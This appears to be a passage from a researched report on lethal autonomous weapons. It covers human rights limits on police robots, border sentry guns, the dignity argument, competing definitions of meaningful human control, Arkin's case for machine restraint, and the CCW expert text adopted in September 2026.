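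His question also covered remote-controlled weapons, although a person decides when they fire. When presenting the report, he said that a remotely controlled machine "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", such as helping people in need, as quoted in UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. This is a reason to limit what police use the machines for, but it does not show that every use violates the right to life, because an operator watching through a camera can still judge whether someone is about to kill.

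These rules also apply to weapons that manufacturers call "less lethal". Rubber bullets and electric shocks sometimes kill, and police must use no more force than necessary even when death is unlikely. Amnesty International (2021) concludes that robotic weapons, lethal or less lethal, cannot comply with human rights law on the use of force without meaningful human control.

The UN Human Rights Committee chose more cautious wording in paragraph 65 of General Comment 36. It said that states should not develop "autonomous weapon systems lacking in human compassion and judgment" and put them into operation, in war or in peace, until someone has shown that their use complies with Article 6 and other applicable international law. The Committee thus put the burden of proof on those who want to use such a weapon, without calling every one unlawful. It did not say who would assess the proof or how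 much would be enough.

The Committee dropped the exception when it addressed protests. Its General Comment 37 of 2020, which Human Rights Watch quotes, said that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly".

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in June 2026 that the weapons his office had warned about were now a reality. BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026) reports that he called on states to update their laws to require human control and ensure accountability. He also said drones had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May. That figure covers drone strikes in general, so it does not measure how much harm autonomy caused.

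### Protest, discrimination and privacy

Human Rights Watch's 2025 report examines six rights and principles: life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and remedy. Its analysis of protest shows most clearly why a target profile is unsuitable for police work. Demonstrators may wear helmets, gas masks or hoods, and some carry mock weapons to make a point. The law still protects a peaceful group if another group attacks it. Human Rights Watch adds that armed robots could deter people from protesting even if they never fired, particularly under a government that already abuses its critics.

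On discrimination, the report cites a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 per cent in one system and above 34 per cent in the other two. The study shows that a system can work well for one group and badly for another, but it did not test weapons or threat detection. A police force would need error rates for each group from its own equipment before using it. Human Rights Watch accepts that human officers also discriminate, but argues that they may learn to check their biases and can answer for them.

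The privacy argument depends more on how engineers build the weapon. Human Rights Watch expects that developing and training AI-based weapons would require mass surveillance, which it regards as neither necessary nor proportionate. That could well be true of a system that identifies individuals or predicts their behaviour, but it is less obviously true of one that recognises the shape of a rifle. The last of the six, the right to a remedy, depends on whether courts can hold anyone responsible for what the weapon does.

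### Armed police robots

The robot in the best-known police killing by robot was remote-controlled, not autonomous. On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, during a protest against police shootings. Officers cornered him in a college building and negotiated with him for hours. They then sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of plastic explosive and detonated the explosive beside him. It was apparently the first time police in the United States had used a robot to kill someone.

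People chose the target and the moment, so the dispute is about whether the killing was necessary. The police chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. Critics replied that Johnson was trapped and that the police could have waited. An explosive charge of that size is practically certain to kill, and the Basic Principles permit intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Whether the police met that standard depends on what Johnson could still have done to others if they had waited. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

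San Francisco debated a written policy for such cases in 2022. On 29 November its Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill when there was an imminent risk to the lives of officers or the public that outweighed any other available option. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but might use them to deliver explosives. Only a few senior officers could have authorised lethal use, after trying other methods or concluding that those would fail. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

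Like the UN's test, the original policy required an imminent threat to life and the failure of other methods. It also kept the decision with a human. The opposition therefore shows that many people object to police killing by robot even when a person is in control. A rule aimed only at autonomous weapons would not address that objection.

Governments have been more willing to accept police machines with less lethal weapons. In 2015 North Dakota barred lethal weapons from police drones but still allowed devices such as stun guns and tear gas. In 2025 Florida funded drone trials in three school districts. A private company's pilots would remotely fly the drones at an armed attacker, and the drones can release pepper spray. Because people operate them, these drones are not autonomous weapons, but they raise the questions Heyns asked in 2014, including how well someone watching through a camera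 can judge the force needed.

### Sentry guns and borders

Police work comes closest to autonomous weapons at borders. According to Heyns's 2013 United Nations report, Samsung Techwin sentry robots in the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea detected people with infrared sensors. Humans operated them, but they had an automatic mode. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of such guns, quotes a Samsung engineer explaining the thinking behind them: "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." But North Korean soldiers have crossed that border to defect, and a defector may look much like an attacker to an infrared sensor.

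Until the 1980s, East Germany's border with West Germany had mines and automatic devices that fired metal fragments when someone touched a wire. After reunification, German courts convicted several of the officials responsible, and some appealed to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2001 the Court found that the mines and automatic devices flagrantly infringed human rights, given their indiscriminate effect and the guards' orders to "annihilate" people who crossed.

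The former head of East Germany's border troops had argued before the Human Rights Committee that the mines lay in fenced military zones with warning signs, and that people knew the danger. The Geneva Academy notes that this closely resembles the argument for automated sentry guns. In a later case about a minefield on a Turkish village's grazing land, the European Court held that a fence and signs were not enough to keep out civilians, including children. But the East German ruling is a limited precedent, because the Court condemned a whole policy of stopping people from leaving the country at any cost and so did not decide whether an automatic gun could ever be lawful.

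It is not always clear whether the rules for war or for policing apply to such a gun. The study argues that a gun guarding a peaceful border remains under human rights law even if it shoots a foreign soldier, because a machine cannot form a state's intention to go to war. During a war, the stricter policing rules may also apply at a checkpoint or around a detention camp if soldiers have enough control to make arrests. Lawyers disagree about exactly when each set of rules applies. Because the applicable law can change while the gun is switched on, the Geneva Academy concludes that people must supervise it closely enough to notice the change and adjust what it does.

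### The argument from dignity

Better sensors and software might eventually resolve many of these objections, but the argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. It holds that every person has a worth that does not depend on their usefulness to others, so anyone who takes a life should recognise what they are destroying and accept responsibility for it. A machine can do neither, because it matches sensor readings to a profile and fires. On this view, a killing by a machine wrongs the victim even if a careful officer would also have fired.

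Human Rights Watch judges both the process that leads to a killing and the result. In his 2013 United Nations report, Heyns called the question of whether machines should decide whom to kill "an overriding consideration". If it is wrong in principle, he argued, no level of technical skill can justify it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on attack, but holds that dignity requires people to make decisions involving conflicting values.

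Heyns also reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's legal version of the argument, which is that a killing is inherently arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, if no human decides to use lethal force. The Human Rights Committee did not go that far in 2018, since paragraph 65 leaves room for someone to show that a weapon's use is lawful.

One reply to the dignity argument is that bombs and mines cannot understand what they do or respect the people they kill either. A crew that fires an artillery shell may never learn who it killed. If this does not make artillery an affront to dignity, it is unclear why a more selective weapon should be one.

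An autonomous weapon differs from a bomb in how much of the choice a person leaves open, which varies from one attack to another. A bomb only carries out a person's decision, whereas an autonomous weapon replaces part of it. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has also decided to use lethal force, and may know as much about the likely victims as a gunner who shells a wood at night.

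Heyns accepted the comparison with mines and used it to support his argument, writing that one reason for banning them was the absence of a human decision to kill. The 1997 mine ban treaty gives this limited support, because its preamble focuses on the people, mostly civilians, whom mines kill and maim every week. That objection is to the harm mines cause, and it would largely not apply to a mine that harmed only soldiers.

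A better answer is the ICRC's argument that an autonomous weapon removes the chance to show mercy by sparing an enemy. Many older weapons never offered that chance, as Heyns implicitly recognised when he spoke of a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". The argument is therefore strongest where an autonomous weapon would replace a person who could see the target, and weakest where it would replace an artillery barrage.

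The argument also implies refusing to use autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, which would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that humans make the decisions. Heyns acknowledged this possibility and still thought the question of principle came first. He feared that machines built to meet the law's minimum standards would never do better, as people sometimes do. But the civilians who would die as a result have dignity too, and the argument includes no reason why their claim should count for less.

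The argument from dignity conflicts less with the law on policing than with the law of war, because police officers must already consider the individual in front of them. In war, soldiers may kill enemy fighters because of their status or role, without considering them as individuals. Supporters of the argument want more than the law of war now requires, so they have to persuade states to change it.

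## What makes human control meaningful

Governments broadly agree that people should keep some control over the use of force, but they don't agree on how much. Sufficient control is usually called "meaningful human control", which means that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. Campaigners, military analysts and philosophers have each tried to work out what that requires. Their answers overlap considerably but lead to different verdicts on weapons and software that armies already use.

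### Where the phrase came from

The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase in April 2013 while criticising British policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 doctrine paper from his own ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that the minister's promise needed more detail, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements:

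- **Information:** the operator and planners know the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects, and why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target.
- **Action:** a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Human action alone does not make control meaningful. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for CCW delegates that November, describes someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The idea had already reached the UN by then. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* quotes Heyns telling the Human Rights Council that humans should retain "meaningful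 control over weapons of war".

Article 36 (2016) expanded the list to four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for users to understand how it works. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must make a timely judgement, and may need to be able to step in later if the weapon operates for a long time. Accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that two academic reviews found much the same four conditions in the definitions others had proposed. There is more agreement on which conditions are needed than on how much of each is enough.

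The group Article 36 argued that a larger search area or a longer search reduces control by making the outcome harder to predict. This holds when the surroundings are equally complex, but a wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. The group also feared that armies would stretch the legal concept of an attack until one judgement covered a week of strikes across a province. It put "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control" to prevent this, but many people who took up the phrase left those words out. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted that, without them, it was unclear whether people were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

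### A definition based on existing weapons

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from how armies already fight. They rejected any definition that would rule out weapons in uncontroversial use. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning network of experts, had proposed such a definition in 2014, which required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of aborting the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and have long used weapons that can't be stopped once launched, such as a thrown rock.

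One definition of meaningful human control has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Finally, good design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre's definition differs from Article 36's mainly in not requiring a chance to intervene after launch. A missile that nobody can recall still counts as controlled if its crew understand how it behaves and where it fails. The definition also allows several people to share the necessary knowledge. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the planners who chose it, and each person is responsible for their own part.

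Horowitz and Scharre did not decide whether meaningful control should become a new legal rule or only serve as a way of complying with existing ones. CNAS (2015) also took no position when it addressed CCW delegates the following month. The choice matters most for a weapon that could comply with every existing rule. Horowitz and Scharre identified three concerns that might remain even with such a weapon: nobody might be held accountable for a malfunction, people might stop making moral judgements about killing, and a faulty weapon might strike many wrong targets.

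### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) sought a deeper account of control by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he should go out and help a person in the street but be unable to, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but the process is not his own because the reasons are somebody else's.

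Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon and the people around it as one decision-making system. Their "tracking" condition is that this system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander does not want to strike if children are at the target. The system tracks that fact only if two statements are true:

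- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system must then act on what it registers, by holding fire. The test is demanding because the word "would" requires the system to be right in situations that have not arisen as well as in the present one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the desert behind them would have the same defect. The condition does not require perfection, and users may have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose.

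Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for those effects. The person need not meet this condition at the moment of harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

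The same person must understand both a weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then not under meaningful control, even though nobody means any harm and the group as a whole has the necessary knowledge.

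Neither condition requires anyone to press a button when the weapon strikes. The philosopher Peter Asaro and others hold that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they define control by whether the weapon's behaviour would change if the facts or the commander's reasons were different. A weapon can meet that test while nobody is watching, as a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner wants while she sleeps. An operator who presses the button for every shot can still lack control if the machine supplies false reports.

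They think that following official procedures before launch is not always enough. A general may lack the training to make the necessary assessments, such as whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could switch the weapon off in time. In 2018 they also judged that robots could not track the considerations that the law of war requires, so an unsupervised attack in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful control. Machine perception has improved greatly since then, and their account allows that such an attack by a better machine could be under meaningful control. Users can also simplify the surroundings, for instance by operating a weapon only where there are no civilian ships.

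A system can satisfy both conditions and still be used unlawfully. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) also identifies a gap in the account: the reasons for and against an action may not favour any single choice. This difficulty can arise in judging proportionality. A programmer could decide in advance how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify, but would then be making the judgement that the law assigns to the attackers.

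### The dispute over words

Diplomats have argued for years about whether to write "control" or "judgement". *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records how Australia explained the two words at an online CCW meeting in May 2025. Judgement referred to commanders' decisions, including whether to use a weapon, and control to the measures that determine the weapon's effects, such as testing and limits on its operation. A state that promises only judgement, as the United States does in its Directive 3000.09, can keep that promise by having a commander make an informed decision to deploy the weapon, while a state that promises control must also provide the means to limit what the weapon does after that. The United States opposed joining the two words "in a single package" because states would interpret it differently, and wanted to list specific measures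 instead. A list would be clearer, but it would leave armies without a general duty to keep control.

The choice of adjective has a similar effect. Article 36 conceded in 2016 that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and not tied to context, which suggests a minimum that applies everywhere. The compromise in the Geneva drafts, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", allows the amount of control to vary, which suits states that rely on automatic defences at sea. At a meeting in May 2025, Germany, Brazil and the United Kingdom supported the compromise, as did Austria and Belgium, though those two would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Human Rights Watch told the meeting that the level of control available should determine where an army may use a weapon,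 and not the reverse.

Detailed duties matter more than either adjective, and states have removed some of them. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text that the CCW's experts adopted in September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, so it lacks most of Article 36's requirements for the technology.

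Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "control" with "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. Their model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. They argue that direct control slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. Under their proposal, armies could use machines that are out of contact.

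This criticism is partly misdirected, because Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, while neither Horowitz and Scharre nor the Delft philosophers require a live link. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues themselves mark as inapplicable to machines in their comparison. Because a machine cannot refuse an unlawful order as a human subordinate can, its commander must judge in advance what a subordinate would have judged on the spot.

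Other sceptics think the phrase is too vague to be law. Liu and Xu note in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that no definition is generally accepted. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that international consensus extends only to the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. If a treaty contained only the phrase, every state could sign it and carry on as before. The objection is weaker if the phrase is a heading for specific rules, which is how Article 36 defended it in 2025. IHL already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", although armies and courts have had decades to work out what they mean.

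Some authors have tried to make the idea more exact. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposed a test based on time, geography and "discernment". Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, went as far as a formula for cyber weapons. It scores from 0 to 1 how well a state can understand the weapon (U), predict it (P) and override it (O), how much time there is to intervene (T), and how well others can audit what happened (A):

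Control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, scores 0.44 on the formula from Nayak and colleagues, and the pass mark in one of their examples is 0.875. A weapon that scored zero on time and perfectly on everything else would reach 0.90 and pass, even though nobody could react before it did harm. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require each score to be checked separately, and they describe the weights as illustrative. People still have to make the judgements behind a verdict, though the formula makes those judgements visible.

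### Three cases

Three cases show how these accounts differ. In the first, a warship's crew switch their gun to automatic as missiles approach over open sea. They watch it fire and can turn it off. In the second, a commander sends a drone with no radio link to search 400 square kilometres for tanks for six hours. In the third, an officer receives 120 proposed targets in an hour, which gives him thirty seconds for each. His screen shows a name, a location and a score. Horowitz and Scharre discuss ship defences directly, but most of the other verdicts in the table are inferences from the conditions each account sets.

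| Account | Ship gun | Drone searching for tanks | Officer with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Not controlled: no time to deliberate | Not controlled: no view of the area and no way to abort | Not controlled: too little time |
| Article 36 | Probably controlled | Not controlled unless the area and time shrink | Not controlled: he does not know why each target is listed |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Controlled | Controlled if the commander knows enough about the drone and the area | Not controlled if he approves by reflex |
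| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Controlled if it responds to the right facts and the crew understand it | Possibly controlled, on the same conditions | Depends on the software and on who understands it |
| Context-appropriate control | Controlled | States disagree | Outside the Geneva text, which covers only autonomous weapons |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Controlled | Controlled within the commander's intent | Unclear, because the software only advises |

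Only ICRAC's standard excludes the ship gun. At least 30 countries had automatic defences of this kind by 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre, so a treaty with that standard would have attracted little support from them.

The accounts disagree about the drone because they differ over whether knowledge at launch can replace supervision later. Horowitz and Scharre's commander might know enough in an empty desert, but probably not in a farming valley, since Article 36 warned that a weapon seeking engine heat might strike a tractor or a school bus. Article 36 would compare the drone with an artillery shell that searches a small area for a short time, and ask the commander to accept similar limits.

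Under the Delft account, better software could make up for a larger area of operation, because a drone that reliably recognised a school bus and held fire would be tracking what the commander cares about. Article 36 warned against this reasoning in November 2013, fearing that claims of more sophisticated sensors and programming would persuade armies to let weapons operate over ever wider areas for ever longer periods. The warning is justified when the claims come from a manufacturer, but less persuasive if independent trials in similar terrain support them.

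The officer, who approves every strike, may have less control than a ship's crew who approve no individual shot. He makes a near-time decision 120 times in an hour, more than anyone in the other cases, but has little information to base it on. Naming him as the responsible person would not satisfy the tracing condition either because, as Kozlovski explains, he would also need suitable training and a system that let him act on his responsibility. The list might still be under control in the Delft sense if the software responded to the right facts and a senior commander understood its limits, but the officer's approval would then contribute almost nothing to that control.

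### If machines make fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, challenged the assumption behind all these accounts, that human control is worth having. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that robots could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He pointed to their restraint and lack of panic, which Heyns later acknowledged, and to their ability to combine information from many sensors quickly. He also cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

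Arkin also designed the "ethical governor", software that checks each strike a robot is about to make against rules derived from the laws of war and the army's own orders, and blocks the strike if it breaks one. He expected robots to do better than people, not to be perfect. He supported a pause in deploying autonomous weapons until they could meet that standard, but opposed a permanent ban.

If he is right, requiring human control leads to avoidable deaths. If soldiers on a certain kind of mission wrongly kill ten civilians in every thousand strikes and a machine would kill four, insisting on soldiers means six more deaths per thousand strikes. Those six people gain nothing from a human having made the decision.

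One reply is that the machine's error rate is hard to know in advance. The husky classifier looked accurate because its test pictures resembled its training pictures, and a battlefield may not resemble the test range. Errors may also cluster, because every weapon running the same software may repeat a mistake that one soldier would make once. Nor does a lower error rate guarantee fewer deaths. If an army made three thousand strikes instead of one thousand because machines put no soldiers at risk, a rate of four deaths per thousand strikes would mean twelve deaths. These are reasons to demand strong evidence, and they lose force as the evidence improves.

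Article 36 raised a more basic difficulty in 2013 when it objected to the British ministry's description of proportionality and distinction as problems for a machine to "solve". A weapon can identify a tank correctly or incorrectly, but it is hard to say that a machine makes fewer errors in judging proportionality, because there is no agreed point at which civilian harm becomes excessive. Article 36 added that the law has force because people choose to obey it when they could do otherwise. These objections answer Arkin's argument on proportionality, but they do little to answer his argument about the many civilians who die because someone mistook them for fighters.

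Arkin's governor also does not require removing the person. An army could install it on weapons that soldiers fire, so that a strike went ahead only if both the soldier and the software allowed it. This should prevent some errors that either would make alone, provided that soldiers did not simply defer to the software. Waiting for a soldier's approval would lead to deaths in some emergencies, such as when a missile is seconds from a ship, but nearly all the accounts already permit automatic fire in those cases.

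Arkin's argument is therefore strong against a rule that a person must approve every strike, whatever the results, but much weaker against Horowitz and Scharre or the Delft philosophers. A commander who chooses a weapon for its proven record, and uses it only in the conditions where it was proven, is exercising control as they understand it. The hardest case would be a machine that killed fewer civilians in realistic conditions and did worse whenever a person could overrule it. Only grounds such as dignity or accountability could then justify requiring a human decision for each strike.

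## The rules states agreed in 2026 and the dispute over a treaty

None of these accounts of control binds a government. The closest states have come to a shared account is a text that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 5 September 2026. The text is not a treaty. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", so it drafted the contents of a possible agreement and left open whether that agreement would be binding.

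The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks. He told a preparatory meeting the following week that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists drafts from December 2025 and from June, July and September 2026, and the final report. Wording and paragraph numbers changed between versions, so the December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a good guide to the structure of the adopted text but not to its exact words. The adopted wording was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

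### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The definition also covers weapons used only to destroy objects, so a munition that attacks only unmanned radars counts as "lethal".

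By September the wording had become "is capable of". Hours before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that these words govern the whole definition, and that neither what a system was designed to do nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons by these criteria but had not adopted them.

Suppose a company sells a drone that a pilot normally flies and fires, but which can pick its own targets if the radio link fails. If the test were primary function, a government could call it a remotely piloted drone and keep it outside the rules. The capability test covers it, along with sentry guns that humans usually operate but that have an automatic mode. Nobody has to prove what the designers intended. But the definition covers so much equipment, including the ship-defence guns that navies will not give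 up, that the rules must allow for very different uses.

The chair also explained the definition's other limit, the phrase "specific group of targets", as a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A commander who identifies six tanks in a field and sends munitions against them has chosen the targets, but if the commander sends the same munitions to attack any tank they find, the commander has chosen only a category and the weapon selects the individual targets, so the definition applies. Without this explanation, an army might have described "all armoured vehicles in the valley" as a specific group and avoided the rules.

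The US delegation counted the definition as one of the group's two main advances and said that agreement on it had "long eluded us". That agreement may not be firm, because the December draft allowed states to modify the definition later and to exclude certain types of system, and Türkiye stressed in September that it considered the definition merely descriptive.

### Two tiers of rules

The text follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Guterres and the ICRC's president proposed this in 2023, and by September 2026 it had support from governments that agreed on little else. The Swiss delegate named it as one of three tests for the final draft, and the US delegate adopted the same tests and thought the draft met this one (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 3 September).

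In the December draft, the first tier prohibits three things:

- using autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL
- using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires
- using them to attack civilians or civilian objects

All of this is already illegal. The rule on effects is the most useful of the three because it applies a general principle to the typical problem with these weapons. But since it refers to what IHL requires, governments that disagree about IHL will also disagree about which weapons the rule bans.

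The second tier covers weapons that remain lawful. The December draft calls on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States are also to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and to ensure that it can be switched off in time or disable itself. The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and steps against automation bias. Most of these provisions use the word "should", whereas the prohibitions are absolute.

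In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC asked for additions so that the text would do more than restate IHL. The main one was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC based on the difficulty of recognising civilians and people who are surrendering or injured. Disagreement over whether to add new prohibitions helps explain why the two-tier approach is popular. Governments that don't want them can accept a first tier made up of existing law, and those that do can accept the same structure in the hope of adding to it later.

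### Control and human judgement

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some states wanted to go further and make such control binding throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In the final week the chair instead proposed "control and human judgement" and moved the reference to context into a separate paragraph.

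Delegates argued at length over the change in word order. In the debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Israel said that the old phrase "strongly invites" people to read it as a demand for continuous human supervision. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the broad set of measures armies use to control weapons, and that the essential thing is to keep legal judgement human. Pakistan feared that if "human" described only the judgement, someone could claim that a machine controls itself. Norway called the original phrase "already a major concession", but was willing to accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control. Greece, Canada and Colombia were also prepared to accept it.

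The more important disagreement was about what people must be able to do after activating a weapon. The chair's proposal allowed them to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with IHL. Ireland wanted people to also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Israel objected that even the chair's version could require a human determination for each use, and wanted the paragraph to specify the lawful result and leave the decision process to states.

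Singapore objected to Ireland's wording because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for an operator to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant control, but that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Norway thought a decision before activation would sometimes be enough, but not always, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean reassessing an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan added that under the chair's wording, a commander could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply, even with no means of restraining it afterwards.

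Norway's reply largely answers Singapore. An interception takes only a few seconds, so circumstances usually have no time to change in a way that calls for a new judgement. But if a drone searches for tanks for six hours, families may drive into the area in the fourth. The commander's forecast at launch might satisfy the chair's wording, while Ireland's wording would also require a way to respond to the families' arrival.

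The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It considered the measures in the next paragraph, such as limits on area and duration, to be a mandatory minimum. Israel, by contrast, wanted to introduce them with the words "can include, where appropriate".

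According to the chair's summary, the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate said people may exercise them directly or indirectly. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on applying them was missing.

### What Türkiye put on record

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye set out its conditions for joining the consensus. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

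Norway and the ICRC, which opposed Türkiye, did not demand constant control either, but Türkiye's other reservations went further. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has. It did not accept that the passages that use the word state customary law. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

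Türkiye could accept every paragraph while maintaining that none gave it a new duty, which shows how little a state had to concede to join the consensus. Such a statement does not change the text for other governments.

### What the final drafts lost

Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The December draft had already undergone other changes by then.

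| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design and development |
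| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch; international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | Added by July 2026, then removed |

The last four requirements were in the July draft but are not in the adopted text. On 2 September Mexico welcomed their "introduction", as the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) records. The next day the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed IHL terms and that states interpreted them differently. He tried unsuccessfully to keep them by adding definitions.

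The objection describes existing law correctly, since no IHL treaty requires a weapon to be explainable. It is a less convincing reason for deletion, because the group's task was to draft elements of a possible new instrument, which could have gone beyond existing law. The requirement that remains in the chair's summary is that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible understood the weapon's capabilities and limits. The chair weakened this on 3 September because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure.

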